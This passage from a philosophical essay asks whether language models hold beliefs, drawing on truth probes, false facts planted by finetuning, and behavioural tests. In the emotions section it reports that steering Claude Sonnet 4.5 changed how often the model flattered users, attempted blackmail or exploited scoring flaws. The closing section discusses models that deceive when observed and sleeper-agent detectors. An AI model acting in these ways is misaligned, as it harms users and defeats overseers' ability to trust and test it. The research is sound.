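- The scientific community accepts the sentence.
- Textbooks assert the sentence.

A probe could even do better with one of these if some labels are wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the statement that humans have five senses, labelled as true. This claim often appears in textbooks but is not clearly true, since people also sense balance and the position of their limbs.

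Levinstein and Herrmann extend the objection to coherence. They point out that, for any property *P*, the probability that a sentence is true and has *P* plus the probability that it is false or lacks *P* equals 1. This is correct, but the coherence test uses the sentence's negation, and a probe for "true and commonly believed" would measure whether the *negation* is true and commonly believed. Few people have any view about the atomic number of scandium, so the probe would give 0 both to the true statement that it is 21 and to its negation, and the two values would not add up to 1. Coherence therefore excludes some rivals, but it does not exclude "person X believes it" if X is consistent and has an opinion on every sentence in the data.

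A probe could also be accurate for a reason unrelated to what the model believes. In another of their examples, someone forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs. He buys stocks according to his own predictions, so the use condition correctly identifies those as his beliefs.

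Researchers can at least measure how much a probe's results depend on its labels. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on sixteen open models to separate true statements from the rest. They then changed the definition of truth, for example by relabelling statements that are neither true nor false, and measured how far the probes' boundaries moved. If a boundary moves far, it reflects the researcher's definition more than any division the network makes.

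### All four conditions at once

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the whole list to decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. The study used linear probes, with controls similar in purpose to control tasks, on two kinds of activation. One was the *residual stream*, the running vector for each token that successive layers read and add to. The other was the output of single *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

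| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for true and false statements | Strong in large models |
| Use | Pushing activations along the probes' directions | Reliably changes the models' behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes tested across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data | Truth directions consistent across domains |

The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. If they hold up, the vehicle of a belief could be a fairly small component instead of a whole layer. But a large model has thousands of heads, and some will look good by chance, so the case for any one head depends heavily on the controls.

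This is clear progress since 2023, when probes scored no more than 63 per cent on negated sentences even after extra training. But a direction that works across the domains in the training data shows only that the network treats truth alike in those domains. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted uniformity so that researchers could decode verdicts on questions they can't label, and no experiment can directly confirm that the direction still means the same thing for those questions. Coherence, which is supposed to justify saying that a model has *one* view of the world, was only moderate.

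Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard accounts of belief, language models can have *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as belief and desire that concern what is the case. They mention *minimal functionalism*. Functionalism defines beliefs by their role, just as functional accounts define representations, and a minimal version sets few requirements for that role. A state that tracks the truth fairly well and guides behaviour plausibly meets them, whether it is in a brain or an attention head.

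*AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism doesn't settle whether an artificial system can have beliefs until someone specifies the role a belief must play. A functionalist who takes that role from everyday platitudes, such as that people act on what they think, will attribute beliefs to artificial systems fairly readily. A *psychofunctionalist*, who takes it from the scientific study of human minds, may deny that artificial systems have beliefs because they are so different inside. Some theories of consciousness require more still. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for one such requirement, a general system that forms beliefs, chooses actions, and revises its beliefs by monitoring its own thinking.

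So Mendozza and Søgaard's conclusion is conditional, and they present it that way. Someone who rejects minimal functionalism can accept all their measurements and still deny that the models believe anything, because the probe results can't establish which of these theories to choose.

### Falsehoods that researchers implanted

Accuracy is an awkward condition for studying false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein plan to find a belief-like state on questions where the model should be right, then use it to detect where the model is wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) could check this in *Believe It or Not* because they had implanted the falsehoods and so knew what each model was supposed to believe.

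They used 24 false claims of varying plausibility, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others concerned conceivable but false earlier events, subtle technical errors, or egregious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They implanted each claim in three ways:

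- *Prompting* told the model the claim in convincing instructions.
- *Mechanistic editing* made targeted changes to the weights associated with the claim.
- *Synthetic document finetuning* trained the model further on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the claim was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues measured three aspects of "belief depth." The first, *generality*, was whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second, *robustness*, was whether the model kept to the claim under pressure, such as when another model argued against it over four turns of conversation. The third was whether the claim's *internal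 representation* resembled that of a known truth.

Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Finetuned models also used the claims but usually defended them, and sometimes tried to persuade the model arguing against them. Egregious claims held up less well. A model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false.

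The researchers trained linear truth probes on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted claims. For both prompted and finetuned models, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except when the claims were egregious. Yet the prompted models abandoned the claims under pressure. An ordinary truth probe therefore can't show whether a model will maintain a claim under pressure or is only going along with it.

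Slocum and colleagues ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included another 20 true facts that they did not implant. They implanted true facts so that the probe could not succeed merely by detecting that a fact was implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the falsehoods. It missed those implanted by finetuning when they were plausible enough, including all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

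The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe caught. Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". They found that one of these probes partly responded to how normal a text seemed, and that their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Similarly, a person may believe a fact and still remember being astonished when they learned it.

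The model that both uses and rejects the inverse cube law gives us a better reason to hesitate about attributing belief, because it violates coherence. The model relies on the law when it solves problems but not when it criticizes the text. Describing both behaviors is more accurate than saying that it does or does not believe the law.

### A state that tracks what people say

A state could do well on all four conditions without being a belief. Suppose a model has a state that marks how widely people would assert a claim. This state would not amount to believing the claim, but on settled questions it would be accurate, since what people widely assert about those is mostly true. It would be fairly coherent, because people who say that Paris is in France seldom say that it isn't. It would work for any subject, and a model trained to predict human writing would probably use it, because it would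 help with prediction.

Researchers can use common misconceptions to distinguish a state that tracks truth from one that tracks what people say. People often repeat these claims although the model has seen good evidence against them, so a state that marks them as false isn't just tracking what people say. But researchers couldn't use this test to separate truth from scientific acceptance, because they rely on science to label the sentences.

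A state may count as a belief even if it follows what textbooks say at least as closely as it follows the facts. Most people who believe that scandium has atomic number 21 do so because a textbook says so, and their beliefs on such questions follow textbooks in this way. Their state is a belief because of how they use it. They would put 21 into a calculation, which someone who only wanted to know what textbooks say might not do. Whether a state is a belief therefore depends mostly on whether it is used in the right role.

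Researchers could test for that role more directly than they have by changing a candidate state and comparing the effects on the model's answers about whether a claim is true, its answers about what most people say about the claim, and its performance on a task that depends on the claim, such as programming the oven. Changing a belief should affect the first and third but not the second. If a state tracking common opinion controlled all three, the model would be using common opinion to determine what is true, and the case for calling that state a belief would be much stronger.

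Models may be able to distinguish the two. Slocum and colleagues finetuned Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but decided on 450°F. This is a single transcript, and it shows what the model wrote rather than which states produced it.

Anna's cup raises a further problem for any test of single states. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* identifies a part of the activation space, or "slot", that carried the colour whether the question was about Anna or about the world. Swapping the slot's contents between the two cases moved the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the new colour in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A separate mechanism, which the paper calls a router, selected either Anna's belief or reality, depending on the question. The slot seems to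 carry "blue" without marking whether blue is what Anna believes or the cup's actual colour.

If that is right, no test of the slot alone could show whether the model believes its content. The difference between believing that the cup is blue and representing that Anna believes it would lie in the routing. The slot could still pass a use test, because it clearly affects the answers. Causal tests can be too easy to pass, as they also were when flexible maps matched any algorithm to a network.

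States about other people's beliefs are not rare either. In tests on twelve language models, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) found that probes could read characters' beliefs from the activations, with better results in larger models. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels performed at chance, so the results did not come from the probes alone. These states are accurate about the stories and useful for answering questions, but they are not the models' own beliefs because their accuracy is about the characters. Researchers have to rule out accuracy about the characters as the standard before they apply the conditions.

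### Emotions and the reply that belief comes in degrees

The conditions exclude some states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applied them to states related to emotions, using experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found directions in the model's activations for concepts such as fear. Steering the model along these directions changed how often it flattered users, attempted blackmail in test scenarios, or exploited flaws in how a task was scored.

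This is strong evidence of use, but Zare calls it "role-neutral", meaning that it shows the states have effects without showing that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, as an emotion does. The evidence for coherence is partial. Related emotions have similar representations, but nobody has systematically tested whether these representations stay the same when a situation is rephrased, and emotions don't contradict each other as claims do. Uniformity is not established, because the directions worked across different speakers and stories, but this doesn't show that they work across subjects.

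Accuracy has no direct analogue for emotions. Fear can be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation, but this is a standard for how one ought to respond, not a matter of fact. Zare treats the list as general standards for genuine representation and concludes from the mismatch that emotions need a standard of their own. Herrmann and Levinstein offered the list only as a test for belief. Such a test should exclude fear, so on this reading the mismatch is desirable. The emotion-related states may still represent something else, such as the danger in a story.

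Zare's complaint about role-neutral use also applies to belief. When Mendozza and Søgaard push a model's activations along a truth direction, its behaviour changes, which shows that the direction affects behaviour. To show that it functions as a belief, they would need to find, across many tasks, the kind of changes that follow from taking something to be true. Slocum and colleagues' oven code and budget estimates come closer to that, but they altered the model by training it rather than by changing one identified state.

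Herrmann and Levinstein handle borderline cases by treating each condition as a matter of degree. The better a state satisfies the conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. They also point out that we attribute beliefs to people even though people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent. This graded view suits the implanted facts well, because a yes or no in each case would hide how much they differ. The false claim about Indonesia was close to genuine knowledge on nearly every measure, and the inverse cube law was further away. A claim that the model accepted only because of a prompt was further still in its resistance to argument.

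But treating belief as a matter of degree helps only when a doubtful state does poorly on the conditions. A state that tracks what people commonly say could do well on all of them. Raising the standard might therefore exclude the model's shaky belief about gravity long before it excluded that state.

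## Belief judged by behaviour instead of inner states

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs among a model's internal states and propose four conditions for identifying them. But people attributed beliefs to one another long before they knew anything about brains, and they still judge mostly by what others say and do. Some philosophers conclude that a system can believe something without any inner state whose content matches the belief.

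### Everyday belief talk as a shallow theory

Egan extends her account of representation to everyday talk of beliefs. As Orlandi explains, Egan thinks common-sense psychology is a *shallow* theory, one that assumes nothing about how the brain realises beliefs. In particular, it doesn't presuppose the sentence-like structures that Jerry Fodor thought were in the head.

Egan again compares attributing a belief to measurement. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we pick out a physical state by its place on a scale of numbers, but the state needn't have every property of the number. For example, 40 is twice 20, but a room at 40°C is not twice as hot as one at 20°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 104 and 68, a ratio of only about 1.5. Similarly, when we say that a woman believes that it is raining, we use the words "it is raining" to pick out a "causal complex", which is whatever in her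 leads her to take an umbrella. The complex needn't have separate parts that match the words.

Orlandi objects that we can't choose which belief to attribute to someone as arbitrarily as we choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit. We must also distinguish believing that it is raining from hoping that it is. And a realist will ask why "it is raining" picks out the complex behind umbrella-carrying instead of one that produces uncontrollable laughter. The realist answers that the believer stands in a real relation to a representation of the rain.

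The objection about scales seems to compare the wrong things. Once we have settled on Celsius, we can't freely choose between 20 and 30 degrees. Choosing which belief to attribute is like choosing the number, while choosing English or French to describe it is like choosing the scale. Egan can also answer the realist's question with causal facts. Rain usually causes this complex, which causes behaviour that suits rain, so a clause about rain is a good label for it. Hoping for rain has different causes and effects.

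If Egan is right, a language model could have beliefs even if no probe ever found a state that marks sentences as true. It would still need some inner causes that attributions of belief refer to.

### A pattern of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel requires even less of a system's internal states in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Superficialism is the view that whether something believes a claim depends entirely on readily observed facts about it, not on deeper facts such as its brain states or architecture. Behaviourists, for instance, count only actual and potential outward behaviour. On their view, even a solid block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly as a person with that belief would. Such a block is presumably physically impossible, but it shows what their view implies about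 the concept of belief.

Schwitzgebel's own version counts conscious experiences and inferences as well as behaviour. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying them. These dispositions hold only if other things are equal, since a tactful person may keep quiet. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes them outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being disposed to act, think and feel in outgoing ways.

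Schwitzgebel supports this by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and that Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner architecture. We could say that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, but a word for what they have in common would be more useful than separate words for each, for example when we are buying either of them a birthday present. Schwitzgebel thinks this is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe".

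Because his version includes experience, it can't settle whether machines believe things until someone settles whether they are conscious. Schwitzgebel doubts that experts will soon agree about this, so he defines a substitute, *belief\**, that leaves experience out. A language model believes\* a claim if:

- It consistently gives that claim when asked directly.
- It often gives the claim when it bears on another question.
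- It rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance.
- It draws obvious conclusions from the claim and its other beliefs\*.
- It keeps these dispositions unless it meets new evidence against the claim.

This criterion overlaps with Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence and use conditions, but it doesn't require accuracy. So a model trained to hold that cakes bake at 450°F could believe\* it.

The standard excludes some cases. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron and gave iron's atomic number as 27, then listed cobalt as number 27 and changed its answer to cobalt. He concluded that the models of the time probably had no beliefs\* about such matters, although they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Newer models have replaced those, but the same conditions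 still apply, one claim at a time.

### Whether the search inside is too fragile

Another argument for studying behaviour concerns method and takes no position on what belief is. In 2025, David Chalmers set out a programme called *propositional interpretability*, which interprets AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. Friedman and Duede (2026) write in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers usually pursue it by listing the features that define belief and looking for an internal state that has them, as Herrmann and Levinstein do. Researchers hope that attributing attitudes to a model in this way will help people decide when to trust it and how to steer it, as attributing beliefs to one another helps us deal with each other.

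Friedman and Duede think this method is too fragile, mainly because it can't separate belief from neighbouring states such as *acceptance*, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief in 1992. To accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial. Acceptance could guide behaviour, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet most of the conditions for belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Telling the two apart requires changing the evidence and the stakes and observing how the state responds. A probe that has learned only to separate true sentences from false ones can't make this distinction.

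A person's beliefs may also be *fragmented*, with one belief available in one context and a different one in another. A probe tested on a single kind of prompt might find only one fragment.

Friedman and Duede also cite Bürger and colleagues, who found two truth-related directions in models' activations. One generalises to new topics, and the other depends on whether a sentence is negated. Friedman and Duede suggest that this would make models very unlike us, since we don't seem to have a way of representing truth that we use only in some cases. This objection is weaker, because we know little about how human brains mark claims as true, and the direction that generalises might meet the uniformity condition on its own.

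They propose to start from a language model's behaviour in varied circumstances. They treat the model as a participant in conversation and would vary its training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools and the conversation so far. The tests should be *severe*, meaning that the model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis were false. In one study they recommend, Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and observed, without needing to examine activations, whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the issue, their stated views often changed, and their choices changed accordingly.

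But that study has the same gap as the probes. A model whose beliefs had changed might behave the same way as one that was only going along with the conversation, and the study, as Friedman and Duede describe it, didn't vary the stakes to tell them apart. Researchers could also run a probe while varying the stakes.

One of Friedman and Duede's own analogies supports combining the two methods, because it describes a case where observing behaviour showed scientists what to look for inside an animal. Weakly electric fish find their way in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists first studied them by applying signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise that prey produce narrow, local signals until they observed the fish catching prey. When they applied those signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals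 is worth doing, so they disagree with Chalmers's programme mainly about what should come first.

They also differ from Schwitzgebel in thinking that researchers can largely set aside whether models have mental states. They report Geng and colleagues' finding as a change in what the models said and did, which is enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model after a long conversation.

### What a model chooses and what it says decided it

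In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested a limited form of superficialism. They asked models to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. In one theme the options were drugs, rated for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the one that would best improve patients' outcomes over five years. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

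They used three themes and four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without extended reasoning. For each combination, they fitted a formula to 4,800 responses and tested it on 1,200 responses to new problems. If *p* is the probability of choosing option A, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of steps by which A is better than B on attribute *i*, and *β*ᵢ is the weight of that attribute in the model's choices. Suppose *β*₀ is 0, efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety has a weight of 1. Drug A is one step better on efficacy and two steps worse on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal. Efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes −2, for a total of −0.5, so A has a 38 per cent chance of being chosen and the formula predicts B. Freedman and Toni treat the attribute that most favours the predicted option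 as the driver of the decision. Here that attribute is safety, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

The formula correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 36.8 per cent for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software to 85.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy. Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh session, to score how decisive each attribute was, and the overall match was about the same, at 61.3 per cent. Still, the answers weren't arbitrary. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the replacement in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

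The 61 per cent figure probably makes the self-reports look worse than they were. When the formula predicts the wrong option, as it does about a fifth of the time, the inferred driver favours an option the model did not choose. A self-report that gives a good reason for the actual choice is then counted as mistaken. In another analysis, Freedman and Toni instead used the attribute that most favoured the actual choice. Disagreement was 42.0 per cent in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11.0 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

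Some of the remaining disagreement is real. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the inferred one, Freedman and Toni removed each in turn from the problem. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the named one. The formula was therefore often a better guide than the model's own account, although the named attribute also mattered in many cases.

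Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of superficial belief, limited to decisions of this kind, and even that claim may be too strong. Someone could fit a similar formula to the three-unit network that predicted every answer by giving weight to the subject's number and none to the topic, but the network hardly *believes* that the subject's number is what matters. A person who believed that safety mattered more than efficacy would usually say so as well as choose accordingly. When a model only chooses accordingly, a superficialist should regard it as an in-between case, because what the model says is also part of the pattern.

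### Representations without settled dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first because they think models meet five conditions drawn from several theories. These conditions require a model's states to carry information, cause its behaviour, support reasoning that resembles everyday human reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

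Much of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from the Othello and colour experiments. They also discuss a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. At first the network answered the training examples perfectly but did poorly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised answers. With more training it learned a general method and then lost the memorised answers. Goldstein and Levinstein use this case against the claim that models only memorise. They admit that their conditions can be met to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them.

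They consider the second question open. Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools, can break a large task into steps, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. It seems natural to explain this by what the agent wants and what it thinks is in the files. But the user sets the goal, each session usually starts without memory of the last, and the agent's tendencies may be a patchwork left by different stages of training.

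Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, since a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes.

The first reply makes stability too easy to achieve, because if every change of wording produces a new agent, no agent can be unstable under such changes. But an agent's dispositions include how it would behave if circumstances were different, including if someone had asked the question differently. The second reply is testable, because a model disposed to please users would change its answers in predictable ways with different users.

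Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to answer by looking inside a model, since researchers have complete access to its internals and less behavioural evidence than they have about people. However, behavioural evidence is also unusually easy to collect from models. Freedman and Toni could give the same model thousands of slightly different choices, and it had no memory of earlier ones that could affect its answers. Nobody could do that with a person.

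### Arguments that models have no mental states

Grzankowski and colleagues start from the fact that people already attribute mental states to chatbots. If a long conversation persuades us that someone has a coherent outlook and interests of their own, we have reason to think they have a mind unless something defeats that reason. They examine two strategies for defeating this reason for language models.

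The *robustness strategy* points to failures on tasks that a system with the relevant ability should manage. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system may have an ability but fail to show it. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the failure is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although Noah built the ark.

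A superficialist can accept the excuse about "strawberry", because dispositions hold only when other things are equal. But each further excuse makes a stable pattern less plausible. Since superficialists think beliefs *are* such patterns, they should treat widespread failures as direct evidence against the belief, not just indirect evidence about a hidden ability.

The *etiological strategy* appeals to how models arose or how they work, for example by saying a model is "just predicting the next token". Such an explanation makes beliefs superfluous only if it competes with the explanation that mentions beliefs and is better. Often the two don't compete. We can explain a person's action in terms of their neurons without denying that they had a reason for it. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem, so a model might learn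 to reason by learning to predict.

Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience. Human writing is full of such reports, so training on it plausibly explains why models produce them, whether or not the models experience anything. The same explanation applies when a model says "I believe that Paris is the capital of France." Better evidence of the belief would come from tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning belief, such as planning a visit to the French parliament.

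They conclude that neither strategy conclusively refutes all attributions of mental states. This seems right, but the case for such attributions still depends on how robust the behaviour is.

### A look-up table that talks like a believer

We can imagine a machine with a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply next to it. Nobody could build such a machine. If a person sent 20 messages and each could take only 1,000 forms, the table would need 10⁶⁰ entries for the last reply alone, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But if the machine existed, it could talk exactly like someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France.

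A behaviourist who thinks conversation is enough for belief must say that the machine believes this. Schwitzgebel would have to say that it believes\* it, though he could deny that it fully believes it if it had no experiences. The drawback is that the belief no longer explains why the machine's replies fit together. An engineer could change one entry so that the machine answered "Lyon" when asked for the capital, without changing any other reply about Paris. Schwitzgebel points out that we can explain events by citing dispositions, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. But a glass has one structure that accounts for the many ways it could break, and the table has no such structure to account for the machine's replies.

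Those who think belief requires an inner state with the right content must say that the machine believes nothing about Paris. Yetman likewise treats look-up as the clear case of success without representation. The drawback of this view is that no amount of conversation could establish a belief. If a lifelong friend turned out to work by look-up, we would have to withdraw every belief we had attributed to them, even though we would still predict what they would say in the same way.

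This side must also explain what is wrong with look-up, since people retrieve the capital of France from memory too. The best answer is that a person retrieves one item and uses it for many purposes, while the machine has a separate entry for each conversation. Researchers can test for this by changing a stored item and seeing how many other answers change with it. Egan's view does not settle the case, because it is unclear whether scattered entries could make up one causal complex.

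Any table that someone could build would have gaps, and the machine's replies would break down when a conversation reached one. The machine would therefore lack some of the believer's dispositions, even if no test had revealed this. An engineer who knew how the machine worked could predict the breakdown. A superficialist can use the engineer's knowledge as evidence about what the machine would do, while denying that the architecture is part of what makes something a belief.

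### A model that contradicts its probe

Suppose a nursing robot says the pills are in the cabinet, but a truth probe on its language model classifies "The pills are in the drawer" as true. Goldstein and Levinstein allow for such a case when they suggest that a model may not say what it believes.

If the probe has found a state that meets the conditions for belief, those who look for beliefs in inner states must conclude that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer. Its statement is then a lie or some kind of slip. This conclusion depends on the probe, which may instead have detected where hospitals usually keep pills or where the patient thinks they are. It also depends on behaviour, because a state must guide behaviour to count as a belief. If the robot goes to the cabinet whenever it needs the pills, the state fails this use condition, and there is little reason to call it a belief.

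A superficialist would look at what else the robot does. If it goes to the drawer at pill time, it believes\* that the pills are there, whatever it told the patient. If it goes to the cabinet, sends colleagues there and asks who moved the pills when it finds the cabinet empty, then it believes\* that they are in the cabinet, and the probe has detected something else. Or it may only *accept* that they are in the cabinet, perhaps because someone told it to assume so during a drill. In that case it should go to the drawer in a real emergency. If its words and actions never match, there may be no fact about which place it believes\* the pills are in.

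A drawback of this view is that dispositions include what a system would do in situations nobody has tested. Friedman and Duede mention that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Such a model would have the disposition to deceive all along, but behavioural tests might not reveal it until the deception had done harm. A superficialist therefore has good reason to want probes as evidence of what a model will do. MacDiarmid and colleagues' detector for sleeper agents provided such evidence without anyone having to decide what the models believed, but the researchers could measure its accuracy only because they knew which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.
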